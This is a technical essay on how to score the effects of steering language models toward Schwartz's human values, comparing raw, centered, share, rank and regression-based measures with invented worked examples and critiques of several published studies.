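All four raw changes are positive. The largest is the rise of 14 in universalism after steering toward achievement, but it becomes negative after centering. The row mean for achievement is 13, the column mean for universalism is 11.5 and the overall mean is 9.5, so the expected rise from the row and column alone is 15, one more than the actual rise. The centered changes fit the value circle, with positive entries for power after steering toward achievement and for universalism after steering toward benevolence, but no value's raw score fell.

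For this reason, two-way centering can't support Abootorabi and colleagues' conclusion, as worded, that the better methods suppress opposing values. A negative centered entry shows that an opposing value gained less than expected, and only the raw matrix can show whether accuracy on it fell.

### What the transfer matrix showed

Four of the seven methods build a vector from differences between activations, as most value steering studies do. The other three train a vector until the model prefers the desired answers. On Qwen3.5 9B, the two groups raised accuracy on the target by similar amounts, with gains of 5.5 to 11.7 points across the seven methods.

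The steering methods differed much more in their effects on other values. The researchers averaged the 380 centered entries at each distance around the circle, from 1 step for neighbours to 10 for direct opposites. They then correlated these averages with distance and reversed the sign, so a score of 1 means a steady decline from neighbours to opposites. The methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen3.5 9B, and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained vectors scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

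On Llama 3.1 8B, part of this difference could come from the strength of the effects. Three of the four methods based on activation differences raised target accuracy by 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the trained vectors raised it by 6.0 to 7.5. Weak effects are harder to distinguish from noise, especially with this test set. The researchers held out only about 20 questions per value, so one answer changes accuracy by about 5 points. However, the fourth method, ODESteer, raised target accuracy by only 6.6 points and still had a clearly positive score.

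The vectors themselves also resembled the circle. After subtracting the average of all twenty vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues correlated the pairwise similarities between vectors with those the theory predicts. The highest correlation on Qwen3.5 9B was 0.51, and the trained vectors had no significant correlation. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which is closer to what people use, the highest was 0.33. The paper calculates its p-values as if the 190 pairs were independent, but they come from only twenty vectors, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

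Subtracting the average vector also removes whatever all twenty vectors share, so this circle, like the one in the study by Han and colleagues, is compatible with a large general component. So is the transfer matrix, since two-way centering removes any rise common to all its entries.

### A test that rewards value-laden text

In this study, steering is quite likely to raise accuracy on all values, because each question pairs an answer that expresses a value with one that is supposed to be neutral. If steering toward achievement made the model prefer any answer that appeals to values, its accuracy would rise on achievement, benevolence and all the others. That preference alone could produce a 10-point gain on the target.

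The neutral answers may be another cause. About 97% of the pairs come from a collection of arguments in which a premise supports or opposes a conclusion. The researchers turned each conclusion into a question and used a supporting premise as the value-laden answer. They had a language model write the neutral answer using one of six strategies, such as questioning the cost of the proposal, citing a case where it failed or warning of side effects. Most of these strategies are ways of arguing against the conclusion. If steering simply made a model more willing to agree with proposals, the model would choose the value-laden answer more often for every value, much as an acquiescent person scores high on every item of the PVQ.

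The two kinds of answer also differ in origin. People wrote most of the value-laden answers, while a model wrote the alternatives, which were slightly longer (26.8 tokens on average, compared with 22.2). The main results about the vectors' arrangement held when the questions and both answers were paraphrased, which is evidence that wording didn't produce the circle. But the vectors' common component had already been removed, so wording or agreement could still have a shared effect on raw accuracy.

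Two-way centering removes the effects of all these causes from the comparison between neighbours and opposites, as long as they affect every value equally or differ only by row and column. Because it can't do this for the raw gain on the target, a researcher could measure that gain by comparing two answers that both support the proposal, one expressing achievement and the other benevolence. A general preference for value-laden or agreeable answers would then favour neither.

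### Relevant and irrelevant values as controls

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had people rate the same answers for the target values, other values relevant to the situation, and irrelevant values. Comparing these groups can help identify why scores rose. If steering makes an answer more emphatic, or readers more generous, scores should rise even for irrelevant values. If it only makes the answer discuss the situation more fully, scores should rise for the other relevant values but not for the irrelevant ones.

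The study used 1,501 invented situations in which two values conflict. In one, a person has to choose between a funded residency, six months of independent work on a series about street vendors, and staying at home to help older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. A classifier labelled each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to the situation. The researchers multiplied this number by the user's centered score on the value:

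*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ

The two values with the highest products of centered score and relevance became the targets. If a user's centered scores are 1.2 for achievement, 0.8 for self-direction and 1.5 for tradition, but tradition has a relevance of 0 and the other two have a relevance of 1, the system steers toward achievement and self-direction. Centering gives a negative product to a relevant value that the user rated below their own average, even if that rating was 4 out of 6.

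The table gives the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the user's profile, averaged over 152 profiles from a survey of Americans.

| Method | Alone | With a prompt naming the target values |
|---|---|---|
| No steering of activations or weights | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Activation vectors | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned adapters | 0.38 | 0.52 |

A prompt with the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation did no better than the unsteered model (a correlation of 0.13). A prompt with the user's full value profile reached 0.29, less than one that named only the values selected for the situation. The prompt with selected values also named up to two relevant values that the user ranks low, and told the model to give them less priority. Removing that instruction reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 in a separate test, so part of the improvement came from giving those low-ranked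 values less priority.

The correlations cover only the values relevant to each situation, so they would not change if steering also raised irrelevant values. The human ratings also cover irrelevant values. In 510 evaluations, participants read an answer and rated from 1 to 6 how much it emphasized three relevant and three irrelevant values. Half of the answers came from the unsteered model, and half were generated with the prompt that named the targets.

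| Group of values | Unsteered | Prompted | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 | 0.031 |
| Other relevant | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

For the unsteered answers, the target values are those that the prompt would have named, so both columns compare the same kinds of value. People's ratings of the target values rose, while their ratings of the irrelevant values stayed level, even though these started near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to rise. Selective steering should produce this pattern, which is visible without any correction.

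The irrelevant values are the cleaner control because the prompt didn't tell the model to play any of them down. The group of other relevant values can include values that the prompt did tell the model to play down, and a fall in these could have hidden a rise in the rest of the group.

The check still can't rule out a small general rise. The *p*-value for the targets implies a standard error of about 0.09. If the other changes have similar errors, the data would be compatible with a true rise of 0.15 in the irrelevant values, which would account for most of the gain on the targets. The gain on the targets is also small, less than a fifth of a point on a six-point scale.

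A more serious limit is that participants rated only prompting, the weakest of the three methods that used a prompt naming the targets. The answers about the residency show how another value can enter along with the target. For a user who puts achievement and self-direction first, the adapter's answer recommended taking the residency to help the user's career, then added that the skills and contacts gained there could support the neighbourhood later. Readers might score that answer higher for benevolence than its recommendation deserves. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the three-group check with the stronger methods.

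Poole and Jahanbakhsh guarded against a general rise when they set the strength of activation steering. They compared settings by the logical quality of the answers and by the increase in the target values minus the increase in the opposing values. Raising both sides equally would not have improved this difference. But the difference includes only the values on the two sides of the conflict, so it could not show a rise in the remaining values.

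### Steering a value downward

Steering to weaken a value is another test, because the possible causes of a general rise would then change the other values in different ways.

| What steering changes | Other values when the target is strengthened | Other values when the target is weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | No change | No change |
| A component shared by all the value vectors | Rise | Fall |
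| The style of the text, in the same way for both directions | Rise | Rise |

Suppose steering upward raises the score for an unrelated value by 0.8 and steering downward raises it by 0.6. Half the sum, 0.7, is the change that steering causes in either direction, for example by making the wording more emphatic. Half the difference, 0.1, is the part that changes sign when the steering vector is reversed. This calculation assumes that the two directions have equally strong effects and that the scores stay away from the ends of the scale.

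In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) weakened values by fine-tuning. They wrote 594 short statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values, and recorded how three models rated each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken security, for example, they trained a model to give every security statement a 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest. They also trained a control version on all the original ratings. The control is a better baseline than the model before fine-tuning because comparing the two trained versions removes any effect of training on questionnaires.

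Nie and colleagues measure the fall in the target's rating and the average absolute change in the other ratings on statements that the models had not seen in training. The second measure can't identify a general shift, because it ignores direction. The average absolute change is 0.5 if every other rating rises by 0.5, but also if half rise and half fall by that amount, which could be noise. Reporting the average signed change as well would distinguish the two cases. Since the training explicitly taught the models to leave the other ratings alone, success on similar statements is weak evidence that the other values are unaffected elsewhere.

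The researchers therefore also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and with the verdicts that people more and less committed to that value would be likely to give. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. Someone who values security highly would probably defend the refusal, while someone who cares less about it might blame the writer.

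After weakening, the models' verdicts shifted in the expected direction by an average of 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. The shift varied greatly between values. It was 60.7 points for security on Qwen3 8B, but slightly negative for conformity on all three models. With the same statements, preference training and activation vectors produced average shifts between −3.6 and 1.2 points.

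These figures may include a change unrelated to the target value. The score gives a weight of 1 to the verdict expected from a weaker commitment, −1 to the opposite verdict and 0.5 to the remaining verdict, usually "neutral". Suppose a model initially gives each opposed verdict a probability of 45% and neutral 10%. If training makes the model less decisive, these might become 30%, 30% and 40%. The changes in the opposed verdicts cancel, and the extra 30 points on neutral count half, so the score rises by 15 points although the model still favours neither side. Giving neutral a weight of 0 would avoid this.

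Testing each model on posts about other values would be a further control. If a model trained to give security less weight shifted just as much on posts about benevolence or achievement, the training would have changed how it judges people in general. Testing the ten weakened models on the seven values with enough posts would produce a transfer matrix. Comparing these results with those of the control version would show the size and direction of every change.

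## Comparing the scoring choices on the same data

The same steering result can look like a success or a failure depending on which score researchers report. In the invented example, models A and B both gained 1.0 on Achievement. The table adds model C, which researchers steered toward Benevolence. After steering, each of its scores is 1.5 times as far from the baseline mean of 3.5 as it was before.

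| Value | Baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Security | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.25 |
| Achievement | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| Profile mean | 3.5 | 4.35 | 3.73 | 3.5 |

The next table scores the change in each model's target value in six ways.

| Score of the target | Model A (Achievement) | Model B (Achievement) | Model C (Benevolence) |
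|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gain after subtracting the profile mean | 0.15 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| Gain after subtracting the mean of the other values | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Gain in standard deviations of the profile | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Share of the total | 0.250 to 0.259 | 0.250 to 0.302 | 0.321 to 0.357 |
| Rank | third to third | third to first | first to first |

Models A and B are equal only on the raw gain. For model C, the raw and centered gains are both 0.5 because the profile mean did not change. But Benevolence already ranked first before steering, and it was 1.07 standard deviations above the mean both before and after.

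Steering may have made model C distinguish more sharply between its values, which Schwartz would consider a real difference. Or the rater may have given more extreme ratings because the text was more emphatic. Either way, the centered gain includes the stretch in the ratings and dividing by the spread removes it, so we can't tell from either score which explanation is right.

A stretch raises scores above the mean and lowers those below it. If the team had steered toward Power and got the same profile, it would have reported a loss of 0.75. Models often start with high scores for Benevolence and Universalism, so a stretch could make these values look easier to strengthen than Power. Reporting the standard deviation of each profile would show the stretch. In model C, the standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.40.

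### What each score ignores

A shift adds the same amount to every score. A stretch multiplies every score's distance from the profile mean by the same factor. An order-preserving change can move the scores by any amounts, as long as no value overtakes or ties with another. The table shows how each distortion affects each score.

| Score | Shift | Stretch | Any order-preserving change | What the score discards |
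|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Changes | Changes | Changes | All the other values |
| Minus the profile mean, or minus the mean of the other values | Same | Changes | Changes | The general level |
| Share of the total | Changes | Changes | Changes | The size of the total |
| Centered and divided by the spread | Same | Same | Changes | The general level and the spread |
| Rank | Same | Same | Same | The general level and the size of every gap |

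The net steering effect that Pan and colleagues use belongs in the second row, since it subtracts the average result for the other values.

Shares are a poor way to score ratings. Adding 0.8 to every baseline score lowers Benevolence's share from 0.321 to 0.308 and raises Power's from 0.143 to 0.163. A lenient rater could therefore make power look more prominent in a model's outputs. Shares stay the same only when all scores grow by the same factor, which is plausible for word counts in a longer text but not for a scale that starts at 1.

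Ranks are the most robust to distortion, but they are coarse. If Achievement rose from 3.5 to 3.95 and nothing else changed, its gap to Security would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05, but it would still rank third. In model B, Achievement ranks first, only 0.1 points above Benevolence. If each score has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 0.14, so Benevolence might well rank first in a repeat of the study. Researchers who report ranks should also report how often the target comes first when they resample the prompts.

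Dividing by the spread is impossible when all the scores are equal. Rahman and colleagues had to exclude 12 of their 200 participants from an analysis of profile shape because each had four identical group scores at least once. A model that gives every value a 4 would cause the same problem.

The length of the rating scale matters when we compare gains between studies. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, describe a simple conversion to a percentage of the maximum possible score:

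100 × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Han and colleagues reported average gains of 2.44 points on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6 and 1.12 points on free answers scored from 0 to 10. These gains are 49% and 11% of the available range, so the difference between them is larger than it appears in raw points. Converting to percentages rescales the scores for every value in the same way, so it doesn't correct for a general rise across all values.

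Errors in code can undo a correction. Fischer and Milfont print a line of code for the statistics program SPSS that is meant to subtract a person's mean and divide the result by the spread. As printed, it divides only the mean by the spread and subtracts that from the raw score. The result still changes when all ratings rise by the same amount, unless the spread is exactly 1. Researchers can catch such mistakes by adding the same number to every rating and checking that the corrected scores don't change.

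### Comparing whole profiles

Researchers can measure how far the whole profile moved instead of scoring the target alone. In 1953 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser proposed three distances between profiles, which *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* applies to changes in teenagers' personalities. Each distance is a sum of squared differences between two profiles. The first uses raw scores, the second uses centered scores, and the third uses centered scores divided by a measure of each profile's spread, so that the squares in each profile sum to 1.

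| Distance from the baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.92 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Centered scores | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Centered scores divided by the spread | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0 |

A different model changed the most under each distance. Model A moved furthest on raw scores, but 99% of that distance comes from the rise in its profile mean. Model C moved slightly further than model B on centered scores, entirely because of the stretch. Only model B changed much in the pattern of its values.

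Personalization studies compare a model's profile with a user's instead of with its own baseline. In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 88 similarity measures and grouped the 43 most usable by how they behaved on five sets of emotion ratings. They distinguish a profile's elevation (its mean), scatter (its spread) and shape (which scores are higher than others). Spearman's rank correlation depends only on shape.

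Suppose a user ranks achievement first, benevolence second, security third and power last. The rank correlation with this user is 0.4 for the baseline, model A and model C, and 1.0 for model B. The Pearson correlation also ignores shifts and stretches, but it depends on the relative size of the gaps between scores. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) write in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* that two profiles count as identical under Pearson's measure if one is a linear function of the other. Carlier and colleagues recommend Spearman's rank correlation because Pearson's behaved inconsistently across their data sets.

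A rank correlation doesn't register how much a user cares about each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore add the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets, with shares *p* and *q*, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q* for each value, then

JS = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It requires shares, so researchers must first convert the ratings, and the conversion method determines whether a general rise in ratings affects the result. The table compares two methods for an invented user and a response that gains two points on both values. One method divides each rating *x* by the sum of the ratings, and the other divides each e^*x* by the sum of the e^*x* terms.

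| Profile | Achievement and benevolence | Shares from ratings | Shares from exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 and 3 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 88% and 12% |
| Response before steering | 3 and 1 | 75% and 25% | 88% and 12% |
| Response after steering | 5 and 3 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 88% and 12% |

Achievement was two points ahead of benevolence both before and after steering. If the shares are computed by dividing each rating by the total, the divergence still falls from 0.013 to 0, so steering seems to have matched the response to the user. If they are computed from exponentials of the ratings, the divergence is 0 before and after, because only the differences between ratings matter. Both versions of the divergence change when those differences are stretched. A study that reports this divergence should therefore say how it computed the shares. Dividing by the total won't work for a centered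 user profile, which contains negative numbers and sums to zero.

Carlier and colleagues suggest calculating two very different measures and checking whether they lead to the same conclusion. They do in the study by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, where the divergence and the rank correlation put all eight methods in the same order. The divergence fell from 0.176 for the unsteered model to 0.126 for adapters combined with prompts. A uniform rise can't improve a rank correlation, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower divergence.

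Both measures can show a close match for a reason unrelated to steering. Most people rate happiness higher than anger, so any two people's emotion profiles look similar. Carlier and colleagues remove this shared pattern by subtracting each emotion's average before comparing profiles. Values have a shared pattern too, since most people rank benevolence high and power low. A model that ranks them the same way will match typical users without any personalization.

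Gains are therefore more informative than final correlations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer toward, because users who put them first end up with lower correlations. When they group users by their most important value, the best method reaches a correlation of 0.41 for the lowest group and 0.61 for the highest. Before steering, these groups were at −0.04 and 0.24, so the lowest group gained more (0.45 compared with 0.37). Its low final correlation reflects the unsteered model's value priorities at least as much as any resistance to steering.

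### A regression that separates the two kinds of change

Fischer and Milfont think it is better to estimate a response style in a statistical model than to subtract it without knowing its size. A regression can do something similar for a general rise. Let *y* be the rating of value *v*, and let *s* be 1 for steered answers and 0 for unsteered ones. Then

*y* = μ + βᵥ + γ*s* + δᵥ*s* + error

Here μ is the average level before steering, and βᵥ is how far value *v* was above or below that average. The condition effect γ is the general rise. The interaction δᵥ is the additional change in value *v* and represents a change in priority.

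The data can't determine γ and δ without another constraint, because raising γ by 0.3 and lowering every δ by 0.3 leaves all the predictions unchanged. The usual solution is to require the δs to sum to zero, and likewise the βs. Then γ equals the change in the profile mean, and each δ equals the centered change.

| Effect | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rise (γ) | 0.85 | 0.225 | 0 |
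| Benevolence (δ) | −0.05 | −0.325 | 0.50 |
| Security (δ) | −0.05 | −0.325 | 0.25 |
| Achievement (δ) | 0.15 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Power (δ) | −0.05 | −0.125 | −0.75 |

By default, many statistics programs instead set δ to zero for one reference value, so γ becomes the change in that value alone. For model B, γ is −0.1 with Benevolence as the reference and 0.1 with Power. Achievement's δ is 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A researcher who reads γ as the general rise could therefore report a small fall or a small rise from the same data, depending on the program's reference value.

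Another option is to make the δs of a set of control values average zero, which defines the general rise as the average change in those values. If the three other values in model A serve as controls, the general rise is 0.8 and Achievement's additional gain is 0.2. This suits a study whose control values are unrelated to the situation, because the target no longer contributes to the general rise. But the ratings can't establish whether the true general rise is 0.8 or 0.85.

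In a real study, some prompts produce high ratings with or without steering, so the regression should include a separate baseline for each prompt, as Rahman and colleagues did for each person. They also estimated each group's change relative to the change in a control group, which removes changes shared by both groups. In activation steering, answers steered with a random vector of the same length could serve as the control. If the random vector raised all values by 0.5, disturbing the model's activations would be enough to explain 0.5 of the rise seen with the steering vector being tested.

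The size of an interaction can depend on the scale. Driving 100 km at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use this example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* to explain why some interactions disappear when researchers rescale a measure without changing the order of the scores.

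Model A's interaction is removable in this sense. Achievement rose from 3.5 to 4.5 and Benevolence from 4.5 to 5.3, but the two values rose equally if both increases represent the same amount of additional value expression. This is plausible because a rater has less room to register an increase near the top of the scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, also lists floors and ceilings among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear.

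In model B, Achievement started below Benevolence and finished above it, so no rescaling can remove the interaction. This matters most to readers who doubt that the steps on a rating scale are equal. *Discourse on measurement* argues that if a scale only puts things in order, it is meaningless to claim that one quantity changed faster than another. A reader who accepts this could still say that Achievement overtook Benevolence in model B, but not that it gained 0.2 points more than Benevolence in model A.

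Model C's interaction also remains under any rescaling that treats both conditions alike, because Benevolence rose and Power fell. But a rater who uses more of the scale for steered text than for unsteered text could still produce it. An interaction that remains after rescaling doesn't prove that priorities changed, so the ranks are worth checking too.

### Why gains are noisier than scores

A gain is a difference between two scores, so it contains the measurement error of both. If the scores before and after steering have equal variances, the reliability of the gain is

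(reliability before + reliability after − 2*r*) / (2 − 2*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. With two reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the gain has a reliability of (1.6 − 1.2)/(2 − 1.2), or 0.5. To see why, suppose each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common, leaving a variance of 0.8. The errors don't cancel, so they add up to 0.4, or half the total.

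If the correlation were 0.7, the reliability would fall to 0.33. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, points out that careful studies are prone to this problem because a good measure used twice within a short time tends to give highly correlated scores. Gains can still be reliable when the true changes differ a lot between cases. But most published evaluations that use gains report neither the reliabilities nor the correlation, so readers can't check whether the gains are reliable.

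The average gain can be precise even when the gains on individual prompts are unreliable. Suppose the scores in the example come from 100 prompts and the average gain is 1.0. The individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the average has a standard error of only 0.09. Steering clearly raised the score, but half of the variation in gains between prompts is noise, so a list of the ten prompts on which steering worked best would be unreliable.

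Psychologists have found the same contrast in people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) discusses the Stroop effect, the delay in naming the color of a word that spells a different color. Every attempt in a large replication project reproduced it. But an effect that replicates easily because it is similar in everyone is hard to use for ranking people. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that in the extreme case, where everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect measure can produce gains with zero or undefined reliability.

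Reliability matters when a steering study compares gains across values, prompts or models. Suppose researchers ask whether the values that gain most on a questionnaire also gain most in free text, and each kind of gain has a reliability of 0.5. Even a perfect relationship would then appear as a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging four independent answers per prompt in each condition would raise the reliability of the gain from 0.5 to 0.8, and extra answers cost less from a model than from a person.

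Centering can add noise or remove it, depending on the rating errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, subtracting the average gain of three other values increases the error variance by a third, and subtracting the average of eighteen others increases it by an eighteenth. If the errors come mainly from a rater's overall impression of each answer, they affect all values together, and subtraction removes most of them.

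### What to report for each claim

No single score can support every claim about steering. The table lists five results that together cover the usual claims, and the main weakness of each result.

| Result | Claim it supports | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for all values, before and after | The output scores higher on expressing achievement | A rater who is more lenient toward steered text |
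| Change in the profile mean | Steering caused a general rise, or did not | The cause of the rise remains unknown |
| Centered change, with rank and spread | Achievement rose relative to the other values | A stretch, a ceiling or unequal steps on the scale |
| Change in control values irrelevant to the situation | The rise is specific to the target | A small rise that the study is too small to detect |
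| Choices between the target and other values | The model favors achievement more often in a conflict | Obedience to an instruction |

A study that has scored all the values can report the first three results without new data. Rahman and colleagues report all three for their participants, so they could say that concern for others had lost priority without claiming a comparable fall in its raw score. For model A, a team could report that Achievement rose by 1.0, that the profile mean rose by 0.85, and that Achievement gained 0.15 after centering but stayed in third place. These results support a claim about stronger expression but give little support for a claim that priorities changed.

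Someone who has not seen the steered answers has to choose the control values in advance. Otherwise a team could drop a value from the control set because its score rose. The classifier that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used avoids this problem because it labels the values from the situation alone.

The choice-based test is worth the extra effort because ratings and choices can disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that self-direction scored higher in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire in eight of ten models, by an average of 0.65 across all ten after centering. Universalism scored lower in eight, by an average of 0.53. A team that steered a model toward universalism and tested it only with a questionnaire could overestimate the value's importance in a dilemma. The conflict scores in that study are ratings of free answers, so counting which option the model picks would be a more independent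 check.

Teams should also choose their main score before they see the results. If they choose afterward, they could report a gain of 0.67 for model C by subtracting the mean of the other values, or no gain by dividing by the spread. The main score should be the raw gain for a claim about expression, and the centered gain or the choices for a claim about priority. The other results then help readers judge whether a general rise, a stretch or a lenient rater could have produced the main result.
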